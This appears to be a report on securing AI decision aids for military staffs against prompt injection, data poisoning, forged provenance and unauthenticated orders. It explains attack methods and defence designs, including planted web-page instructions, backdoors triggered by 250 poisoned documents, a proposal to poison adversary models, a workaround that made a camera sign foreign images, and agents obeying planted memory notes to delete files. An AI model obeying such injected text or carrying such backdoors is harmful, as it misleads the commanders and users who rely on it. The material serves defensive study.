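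David C recommends a rule from a social media exchange between two software developers. A model processing someone's text should have only the privileges that person would have. A stranger can't open the brigade's intelligence files or change its records, so a decision aid shouldn't be able to do either while it reads a stranger's web page. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Staff want the aid largely because it reads public posts and secret reports together, and the rule would stop it from doing that in one step.

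The US Army already uses a partial defense. Defense News reported that the Army had awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a commercial model can access. Caspi compared an injected instruction in such a system to an insider locked in one room. The restriction limits data theft, but the instruction can still distort any summary the model writes from the data it can access.

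Developers can also let an agent keep its tools but have each action checked before it happens. Anthropic tested its input filter together with a program that blocks dangerous actions, using 110 web-browsing tasks with ten attack attempts at each. Together they cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 2.64 per cent to zero. However, the researchers had developed the attacks against an earlier model and didn't adapt them to this defence.

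### Designs in which documents cannot choose actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose an officer asks the aid to send division headquarters a list of the enemy units reported today. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. One model sees the officer's request but none of the reports. It writes a short program to fetch the reports, extract the unit names and send the list to division.
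2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs to extract something from a report, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The software labels each piece of data with its source, and checks written rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending a message to an address that came from a web page.

The comment on the football page reaches only the second model. It can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, even if the second model follows it completely. That guarantee depends on the software and the rules being correct, but not on the model recognising the attack.

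The second model can still leave the battery off the list. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't prevent an injection from distorting a summary. Division would receive an incomplete list through the right channel, even though the program had worked as designed.

CaMeL also makes agents somewhat less useful. According to the June 2025 version of the paper, it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test for agents, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. It is least suited to tasks in which a document has to determine the next step. If an officer tells the aid to carry out whatever the division's order requires, the aid has to take instructions from a document, so the software would first need a way to verify that the order was genuine.

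### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Marking, training and detection all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on his behalf. He writes that developers can reduce the chance of a successful attack and the damage it does, but that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

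Attack success rates have fallen quickly in some settings. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. In September, only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded in a test of the same kind of work. But Opus 4.6 had also resisted every attack in a February coding test, and by September a better attacker was succeeding in nearly every coding task it tried on newer models. The tests were not identical, so these figures don't measure a trend, but they do show that a perfect score on one test gives little assurance that models will resist other attacks.

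People who favour security guarantees built into a system's design accept that a model can be fooled. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection in an agent as an authorisation problem, so software outside the model should decide which actions to allow, whatever the model has read. *AutoDojo* partly supports this view, because several such designs still gave protection when the attacks adapted. But *Adaptive Evaluation* also warns that researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed attacks, the same mistake that made earlier filters look better than they were.

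The two sides disagree less than they seem to. David C also recommends ordinary software that restricts what a model can do, citing CaMeL as an early example, and the two arguments concern different failures. A well-designed system can prevent instructions in a web page from making a model send a message or alter a record, but there is no comparable guarantee that they won't affect what the model writes about the page. This matters more in a headquarters than in an office, because a commander may act on the summary.

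### Military warnings and known incidents

Current and former officers warned in Defense News in late 2025 that adversaries would probably use prompt injection to steal files or bias decisions. None described an actual case involving an armed force. Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard, recounted an exercise in which an AI attacker defeated a human team defending a network. The attacker scanned the network and created false user accounts. The exercise shows how fast an AI attacker can work, but it doesn't test prompt injection.

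In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) imagine allies training a shared model and one ally questioning it repeatedly to extract secrets such as missile locations. The paper describes possible threats and does not report tests or incidents.

The public examples are civilian. A researcher hid commands in an online document about horses, and OpenAI's web browser responded "Trust No AI" when a user asked for an analysis. Another researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that might have let an attacker steal emails. Kurakin and colleagues mention scientists who put instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. This resembles the military case because the scientists wanted to influence an assessment and needed no access to the reviewer's computer.

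No prompt injection against a military system appears to be publicly documented. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because armed forces rarely publish their security failures and a unit missing from a summary is even harder to notice than a false radio call. To investigate one later, the brigade would need to have kept the page exactly as the model received it, the model's answer, and every action the model attempted. David C recommends logging this material to detect attacks as well, because an attacker usually has to refine his attack, and a run of failed actions may be the first sign of it.

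## False facts planted in open sources and training data

Suppose the enemy opens a news site for the district instead of using the football club's page. Its lead story falsely reports that the rocket battery drove away this morning. The brigade's decision aid finds the story, summarises it accurately and adds it to the picture of the far bank. Defences against prompt injection don't help, because the story contains no instruction.

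Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated material in the data that an AI system learns from or retrieves. How hard the poisoning is to carry out and to undo depends on where the material goes.

| Where the false material goes | What the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages that analysts and search tools find | A website or an account | While the page or a copy of it is online | Block the page and correct the reports that used it |
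| The document store that a language model searches | A feed or a person that adds documents to the store | Until somebody deletes the document and everything copied from it | Delete it, rebuild the index and repeat the affected searches |
| The data that a developer uses to train a model | A page that the developer collects, or a supplier or employee who handles the data | As long as anyone uses the model, and longer if its successor learns from the same data | Retrain on clean data, since further training may only weaken the effect |

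In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that propaganda has to reach the people it is meant to influence, but the user of a poisoned system may never see the planted material.

### Five texts among millions

The best-known early experiment on document stores is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. They chose a wrong answer to each of a set of questions, then added five texts per question to databases that held millions of texts. One part of each added text resembled the question, or in the simplest version repeated it, so that the search would fetch the text. The rest supported the wrong answer. The language models gave the chosen wrong answer about 90 per cent of the time.

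The software fetched only five texts for each question, so planted texts could fill all five places. The size of the database gave little protection, because the planted texts only had to outrank the few genuine ones on the same subject.

The researchers wrote directly into the database and knew the questions in advance. An outsider can't write into a brigade's classified database, but he can publish pages that the staff may import. He can also guess some of the questions, since an army beside a river will ask whether the bridge is standing. However, the models tested are now more than two years old, and they had no drone pictures to compare with the texts.

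Newer tests have used the live web. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) says they had not. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test that put claims like this to two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. All the claims were about data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover.

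Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village, and its answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that it had found no evidence of this. An analyst could use the Claude answer that GDI prints, which repeated the ministry's claim but added that every report Claude had found came from Russian state media.

Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of them, often with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all 128 answers, and Mistral did so in about 34 per cent.

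### The Pravda network

The largest known effort to fill the web with such material is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, cites counts of more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original content, only material republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They have few readers, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

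Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for NewsGuard, that the network's real audience was chatbots. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of what he hoped for, and the effect needs to be measured separately.

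NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots on 13 questions, repeated from Britain and Switzerland for a total of 416 answers. In July 2026 InternetUA reported on a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. The results differ widely because the studies asked different questions and counted different things.

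| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from Pravda sites | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda claims, from widely debunked to obscure | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
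| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | An election | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

Of the 13 questions in the 5 per cent study, five came from NewsGuard, five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major media had already debunked. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers: 14 to NewsGuard's questions, 20 to those about details found only in Pravda stories, and none to those about debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find nothing better, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, wording some to get past safety filters,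 and mixing answers that flagged a claim as false with answers that repeated it.

The two explanations are compatible. An enemy who invents the capture of a village also creates the data void, because no honest source will have reported the capture.

In the Latvian results, though, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which data voids don't explain. The language of the question made the largest difference. The Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. A decision aid that searches in Russian for local news near the front may therefore bring in more state material than one that searches in English.

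A brigade's questions are more like GDI's than like questions about famous hoaxes, because on the day of a battle there is often no neutral report of whether a village has fallen. The high rates are therefore probably the better guide to what a search of public sources would return, although a headquarters can also ask its own units.

None of these audits shows whether models learned from Pravda's articles in training, because chatbots that search the web can find the articles when somebody asks a question. The articles could reach training data indirectly through Wikipedia, which developers commonly use to train models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited the network's sites.

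### A backdoor from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that to create one, an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share.

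The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

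The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that an army might use to adapt a commercial model to its own documents. Souly and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

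A military attacker would want something subtler than gibberish, such as a model that leaves one type of launcher out of its summaries. The study doesn't show how many documents that would take, and it did not test whether its backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input, but could do so by putting an odd phrase in a public post that the aid is likely to read.

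### Clean data that strengthens the poison

An army that buys training data from several suppliers might check each delivery by training a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how poisoned data could pass that check and still affect a model trained on the combined deliveries.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

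Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect. When the researchers removed the names from the lists, it disappeared.

Their explanation is that the number task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists. Training mostly links German to the task, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this in a simplified formula for *L*, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions containing the trigger:

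L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3 per cent without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76 per cent if they closely match the poisoned ones, but leaves it at 3 per cent if they are unrelated.

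Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small program that recognises handwritten digits, which is closer to software that looks for tanks. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The program then mistook 9.8 per cent of other digits for a 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5 per cent. A painted mark on a vehicle might work the same way.

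The experiments used small models and poison the researchers built themselves, and nobody has shown the effect in a large model or a military one. Clean data also doesn't always help the attacker. In an earlier study by Schrodi and colleagues, drawing a quarter of the data from a clean source almost eliminated the transfer of a hidden preference. But the later experiments are still a good reason to test the final mixture as well as each delivery.

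### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which would also affect civilians who use the same data. They mention reports that Iran has used commercial models to find and target American bases. *From Data to Victory*, an article in a US military journal, defines "analytic superiority" to include degrading an adversary's ability to build and use such models.

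Hershkovitz argues that poisoning suits weaker states and small groups because they can leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it, without having to break into a classified system. A backdoor can also stay inactive until a crisis, and defenders may not know whether a model has been poisoned. He is most worried about sources such as Wikipedia that both analysts and models rely on, because an analyst who checks a model's answer there may find the same false statement.

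He calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of his four main cases involves an armed force. One is a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, and another is a research study on drug doses. He attributes only one of the four, the Pravda network, to a state. The cases show that poisoning is possible, but they don't show how well it would work against a headquarters that also has its own sensors.

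In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military systems in peacetime. The systems would then be more likely to misidentify American equipment. He would have this done as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He thinks using a recruited engineer inside the adversary's programme would be most likely to succeed but would also carry the most risk.

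Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such an operation in peacetime, but would follow its principles anyway. Planners would aim only at military systems, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and seek a concrete advantage.

Conti's legal case is incomplete because Title 50 settles who in Washington must approve an operation, not whether it is lawful under international law. The effect is also hard to keep within military limits. The attacker chooses the false examples but can't control where the adversary uses the model, and a system that misidentifies American vehicles may also misidentify buses. Conti proposes a trigger that works only in defined military situations.

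Experiments have given mixed results on whether phrases that resemble a trigger also set off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that such phrases rarely did. In one of Clarke and colleagues' tests, however, instructions that resembled the trigger raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. American planners probably could not run such a test on the adversary's finished model.

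Conti acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States when it kills civilians. He also warns that American forces are vulnerable to the same attack because they rely on open, commercial and foreign data. This is a strong argument against planting false material on the public web, where American and allied developers would collect it too. Using a recruited engineer avoids that problem, but he might be more useful as a spy, and the adversary could erase his work by retraining the model on other data.

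### Blocking, tracing and removing false material

A block-list excludes known bad sources. The developers of TildeOpen left sites on lists of known disinformation sources and sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, out of its training data. GDI tried a block-list of 191 sites on Claude's web searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. Other sites can carry the same claim, though the test is too small to prove that the list made no difference.

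An allow-list is stricter because it admits only approved sources. It would have kept out the enemy's new district news site, but also the football club's page, which was right about the battery. The brigade could let software read unlisted pages but require confirmation from one of its own sensors before a claim from those pages changes the map.

Tracing duplicates addresses the republishing that the Pravda network depends on. Software can break each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare them:

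overlap = runs that both articles contain ÷ all the different runs in the two

If two articles each have 200 distinct runs of words and share 150, the overlap is 150 ÷ 250, or 60 per cent, which is far too high for independent reporting. The staff can then count the articles as one report and look for the earliest version. This comparison fails if a language model has translated or reworded an article, so the software also has to look for the same unusual details appearing on many sites within hours.

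Dated snapshots, which are saved copies of a source or document store, let staff find out when a false claim arrived and which answers came after it. But a single snapshot can preserve a falsehood. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Wikipedia publishes full copies on a predictable schedule, so a vandal can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving editors too little time to correct it. Comparing several snapshots would expose an edit that appeared in only one. This helps protect training data and background material, but it is too slow when the brigade needs to know whether the bridge is standing tonight.

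Developers can also test a model on questions or pictures that they kept out of its training. These tests catch a model that has become worse in general. They are much weaker against backdoors, because a poisoned model behaves normally on every test that lacks the trigger, such as a painted mark. Testers can improve their chances of finding the trigger by trying features that occur in only one supplier's data.

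If a check finds a poisoned document in a document store, the staff can delete it, but they also have to find every summary that used it. Removing poison from a model is harder. Hershkovitz describes the available methods as immature and costly, and the continued training that Souly and colleagues tried weakened their backdoor only slowly. The dependable remedy is to retrain from a version that predates the bad data, which requires a record of what went into each version.

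That record should stay out of the model's training text. Clarke and colleagues warn that a tag or template found in only one source's data could itself become a trigger. They suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, though they have not tested this.

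## Signed labels and provenance records for data

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and software have done to it. One example is a list of the files that went into each version of a model. A separate database can hold this record, but if somebody copies only the file to another network, the record stays behind. Signing the file and its record together keeps them attached and lets a later reader detect a change to either.

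### From the camera to the summary

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of the bridge on the brigade's route, which is still standing at 5 p.m. Her camera adds metadata, in this case the time, the place and the camera model. It then computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs it:

signature = Sign(private key, Hash(picture + metadata))

The hash has to cover the metadata as well as the picture. If the camera signed only the picture, an enemy could blow up a bridge and then put a later date on an old photo of it intact, and the signature would still match.

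| Step | What happens to the picture | What the brigade can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera signs the picture and metadata | This camera's key signed this picture, time and place |
| Cropping | The editing program keeps the camera's record, adds a note of the crop and signs the new version | The editing program's signature, but not the camera's hash without the uncropped original |
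| Upload | A social media site compresses the picture and deletes the metadata | Nothing, unless another route leads back to the record |
| Collection | The brigade's software saves a copy and signs it | Nobody has changed the copy since the brigade saved it |
| Summary | A language model writes "The bridge was standing at 5 p.m." | Nothing, unless the sentence links to the saved copy |

If somebody had painted a destroyed bridge back into the picture before uploading it, the brigade would have signed the altered version, so its own signature does not show that the picture was genuine when uploaded.

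### Content Credentials

The camera and editing program in this example use Content Credentials, a format for signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the specification. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts advised organisations to prepare for Content Credentials. According to NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), the first step is to preserve metadata when importing, storing and sharing files. Networks without an internet connection may need their own copies of publishers' certificates.

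The agencies also want satellite image providers to consider signing their pictures. Buyers could then check the signatures to detect synthetic images that an attacker had inserted into the supply chain.

A watermark or a fingerprint can serve as a backup when a website deletes a picture's metadata. A watermark is a pattern in the picture that links it to its credentials. A fingerprint is a value that software computes from the picture's appearance and can look up in the publisher's database. A fingerprint has to tolerate small changes, so it might also match a copy from which somebody had erased a tank. An analyst would have to compare the copy with the recovered original.

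The NSA warns that provenance metadata alone can't show whether a picture is "true". The metadata can help establish who made the picture, when, where and how, but not why. A camera that signs its photographs will sign an accurate photograph of an inflatable tank or of a fake picture on a screen.

### The Nikon flaw and other failures

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a user known as Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method. He used a second Z6III, without signing enabled, to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used its multiple-exposure mode, which can build a new picture on an existing one. The camera signed the result, and in a later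 test it signed an exact copy of an AI-generated image.

The camera's software had treated a file on the memory card as if the camera had captured it. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the signature.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked certificates, but existing users could go on signing pictures if they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Online checking tools also still accepted pictures from cameras whose certificates had been revoked. An isolated military network could take even longer to reject such pictures, because somebody has to import the list of revoked certificates.

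The weaknesses go beyond one camera. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed version 2.2 of the specification and a selection of checking tools. They found that:

- tools that follow the rules accept signatures made with certificates known to be compromised;
- an attacker can alter the trusted timestamp, which is supposed to show when somebody signed;
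- the specification lets the hash skip part of a file, and an attacker can make undetectable changes there;
- different tools give different verdicts;
- the programme that certifies products does so without a technical review.

They conclude that C2PA isn't yet reliable enough to depend on. Some of their fixes are now in Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone and version 2.3 of the specification. For now, a headquarters could check for revoked certificates itself, then treat valid credentials as one piece of evidence about a picture.

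### What a missing signature means

Most public pictures have no credentials, so a missing credential is weak evidence of forgery. In a hypothetical example, an analyst thinks a picture is 50 per cent likely to be genuine, then finds that it is unsigned. If 2 per cent of genuine pictures from that district are signed and no fakes are, the estimate should fall only to 49.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of genuine pictures were signed, it should fall to 9 per cent. One rule therefore can't suit every source. An unsigned picture is suspicious if it supposedly comes from a satellite company that signs everything, but not if it comes from a villager with an old phone.

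The NSA advises that missing provenance should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy. It also expects that the public may start to suspect unsigned pictures once signing is common. People near the front would then be at a disadvantage, because many of them can't buy new cameras and some have good reasons not to sign.

A provenance record could expose the villager who saw the tanks. Credentials are voluntary and he could leave out his name, but the brigade needs the time and place, which might still identify him. If his camera signed every picture with its own key, soldiers who found it at a checkpoint could link him to pictures already published. The allied officer who handles him could instead inspect the original, remove identifying details and sign the result for the allied army. The brigade would then depend on that officer's honesty and judgment.

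An enemy can also use accurate credentials to discredit a genuine picture. For example, he could download a photograph showing that a bridge is still standing, retouch a patch of sky with an AI editor that adds credentials, and post the new version. The credentials would correctly record an AI edit, so a filter that discards AI-edited pictures would reject the photograph even though it is still good evidence about the bridge.

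### NATO's confidentiality labels

NATO's labels serve another purpose, which is to control who may read data. STANAG 4774, a NATO standardisation agreement, defines the label, and STANAG 4778 defines how to bind it to the data. Isode (2026), a company that sells military messaging software, prints a label made for an exercise in 2025. It contains:

- the security policy that defines the label's terms;
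- the classification, SECRET;
- permission to release the data to Australia;
- the date of creation, 18 April 2025, and a review date in 2034.

Software compares the label with a user's clearance before it delivers the message. One document can have several labels, for instance one for each paragraph.

The binding can include an optional digital signature, which lets the recipient check that the label is valid and belongs to this data, and that nobody has changed the data since it was signed. The signature usually identifies the originator too. A signed SECRET label on the villager's report therefore shows that the allied army restricted the report, but it doesn't confirm that there are tanks under the trees.

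A source grade such as B3 could travel with the report in the same way. STANAG 4778 can bind metadata other than confidentiality labels, including the descriptions NATO uses to make data searchable. Putting the grade in the confidentiality label would be a mistake, because software uses that label to decide who gets access.

The simplest place for a grade is inside the report, where signing the report would also protect the grade. NCI Agency's *INTEL-FS Spiral 2* (2023) describes a data model for NATO's intelligence software in which a status report has separate fields for the source and an assessment. The source field is optional, so a report can be valid with that field empty.

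The standards are spreading slowly. NATO's catalogue lists the 2017 edition of its binding standard, *Metadata Binding Mechanism*. Isode reports that NATO is moving to make its labels mandatory, but expects some older formats to remain in use for a long time. Protecting small items separately can also be slow. When OGC, which sets standards for map data, tested signed and encrypted containers of this kind, creating and fetching keys took too long once many thousands of map objects each had their own key.

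### What a gateway can check

A gateway, or guard, sits between two networks and passes on only messages that satisfy its rules. In Isode's design, a message from the allied army to the brigade would go through these steps:

1. Software on the allied side converts the message to XML, a text format with named fields.
2. The guard checks that the fields follow the agreed format.
3. It checks that the label exactly matches one on an approved list.
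4. It passes the message to the brigade's network. Traffic the other way needs its own guard.

The rules can be strict enough that the guard rejects a report if the field for the number of tanks contains letters or a number above 500. But if somebody has changed 4 tanks to 40, the report still passes, because 40 is a valid number. A report with an instruction to the brigade's language model in its remarks field also passes, because the instruction is valid text. To catch these, the guard would need information about what the villager saw or how the model would respond to the remark.

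A gateway that translates labels between allies with different security policies can break the proof of origin, because the sender's signature won't match the translated label. The gateway then has to either send the original along with the translation or sign the new version itself, in which case the recipient has to trust the gateway.

### Official advice on data for AI

In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published advice for organisations that train or run AI systems. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version, with quantum-resistant signatures. Organisations should use certified storage devices and keep the history in a signed ledger to which users can only add. A common way to build such a ledger is to include each record in the next one:

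new record = Hash(new entry + previous record)

Anyone who changes an old entry must recompute every later record, and a copy of the latest record kept elsewhere would expose the change. If somebody permanently crops a picture of a bridge, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the developers check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

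Hashes also protect against a cheap form of poisoning. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the owners of some of those sites have let their domain names expire. An attacker can buy the names and replace the pictures. NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the dataset's publisher lists a hash for each picture, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match.

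This doesn't work for pages collected by a general web crawl, because nobody has hashed a trusted original and honest pages change all the time. For these pages, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. The Pravda network's republished stories would pass that test, so the test is a poor one for war news. The agencies also advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists.

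A signed provenance record can preserve false information, but it helps staff trace the summaries that used that information.

### A summary of ten labelled sources

When a language model summarises ten labelled sources, the result is a new document, and none of the ten signatures covers it. The staff need rules for what it should inherit:

| Property | What the summary should have |
|---|---|
| Classification | The highest of the ten |
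| Permission to release | Only the countries that may see all ten |
| Time | The time of each observation, next to the claim |
| Source grade | The grade of the report behind each claim |
| Origin | A link to each passage used, with its hash |
| Signature | A new one that identifies the system and model |

The first rule matches NSA's advice to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. The staff could also label each sentence separately, as STANAG 4778 allows, and share the unclassified sentences more widely.

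Averaging the grades would be misleading. If nine reports about artillery are graded B2 and the only report about the bridge is graded F6, the average looks good even though the claim about the bridge, which matters most, has almost no support.

The links probably have to stay in the decision aid's database, because Content Credentials are least tested for text, where metadata stored with a file often can't be relied on.

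Ordinary software can use the hash to confirm that a cited passage exists and is unchanged. It is harder to check whether the passage supports the sentence. In 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang had people examine the citations of four AI search engines. The citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences on average, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those systems are long out of date, and no comparable figures for Maven or another military decision aid appear to be public.

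A brigade could measure how often its AI aid's claims are supported by checking a sample of them against their sources. Even if 95 per cent were supported, a summary with 20 claims would have only a 36 per cent chance of having every claim supported, assuming the errors are independent. An officer with two hours before the column leaves could start by checking the claim that the bridge is standing.

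## Authenticating orders to AI agents and orders drafted by AI

Suppose the brigade lets its decision aid schedule the drone, so the aid can send it to check the bridge before the column leaves. The aid is now an agent, and people will send it orders. At 2:10 a.m. the aid receives a digitally signed message telling it to move the drone to a road south of the river.

### Why a model should not check the signature

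A language model can't reliably check a digital signature by reading it. The check requires exact arithmetic on numbers more than 70 digits long, and changing one character of the order must change the result from valid to invalid. A model predicts likely text, and "signature valid" is likely text after an order that looks official. The model could call a verification program, but the result would arrive in the same stream of text as the order, and an enemy could write "signature verified" in the order.

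Models also judge claims of authority badly. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted notes in the memory of file-managing agents that told them to delete everything. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a note with dramatic override headings. In 84 per cent of 150 trials, it obeyed a calm request that claimed no authority, and it obeyed one that appealed to consensus in all 150. Across 50 more varied prompts and 29 systems, the average deletion rate ranged from 1.2 to 20 per cent, depending on which attempts counted as deletions. Rates this sensitive to wording and scoring are a poor basis for trusting a model to decide who may command a drone.

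### Checking the order outside the model

Ordinary software can do the checking before the model acts on anything:

1. Check the signature and freshness, much as a drone does with signed commands. The signature must also cover the recipient and expiry time.
2. Check that the order has not expired.
3. Look up whether this sender may order this action, with this equipment, in this area.
4. Pass on a structured command with fixed fields, such as the drone's number, the task, the coordinates and the end time.

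The 2:10 message comes from division's supply officer, who wants to watch the road for fuel trucks.

| Check | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It matches the supply officer's key and the text is unaltered | Pass |
| Freshness | He sent it at 2:09, with an unused serial number | Pass |
| Expiry | It is valid until 2:40 | Pass |
| Authority | He may order fuel deliveries, but only operations staff may move the drone | Refuse |

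The drone stays where it is. The software sends the request and the reason for rejecting it to the brigade's operations officer, who can issue the order himself if he agrees. The weak point is the list of who may give which orders. If the operations officer is killed and nobody updates the list, the software will reject his deputy's orders.

Leong built a checker of this kind, and it rejected all 750 forged, altered, out-of-date, reused or unsigned records before any model ran. That result was predictable because such checks are exact, so the mistakes that turned up are more useful. The software at first accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its age was negative and so under the limit. A simple check of folder names would also have allowed all 34 attempts to delete files through a shortcut inside the permitted folder that pointed outside it. Drone software could make the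 same mistake if it checked a patrol area's name but not its coordinates.

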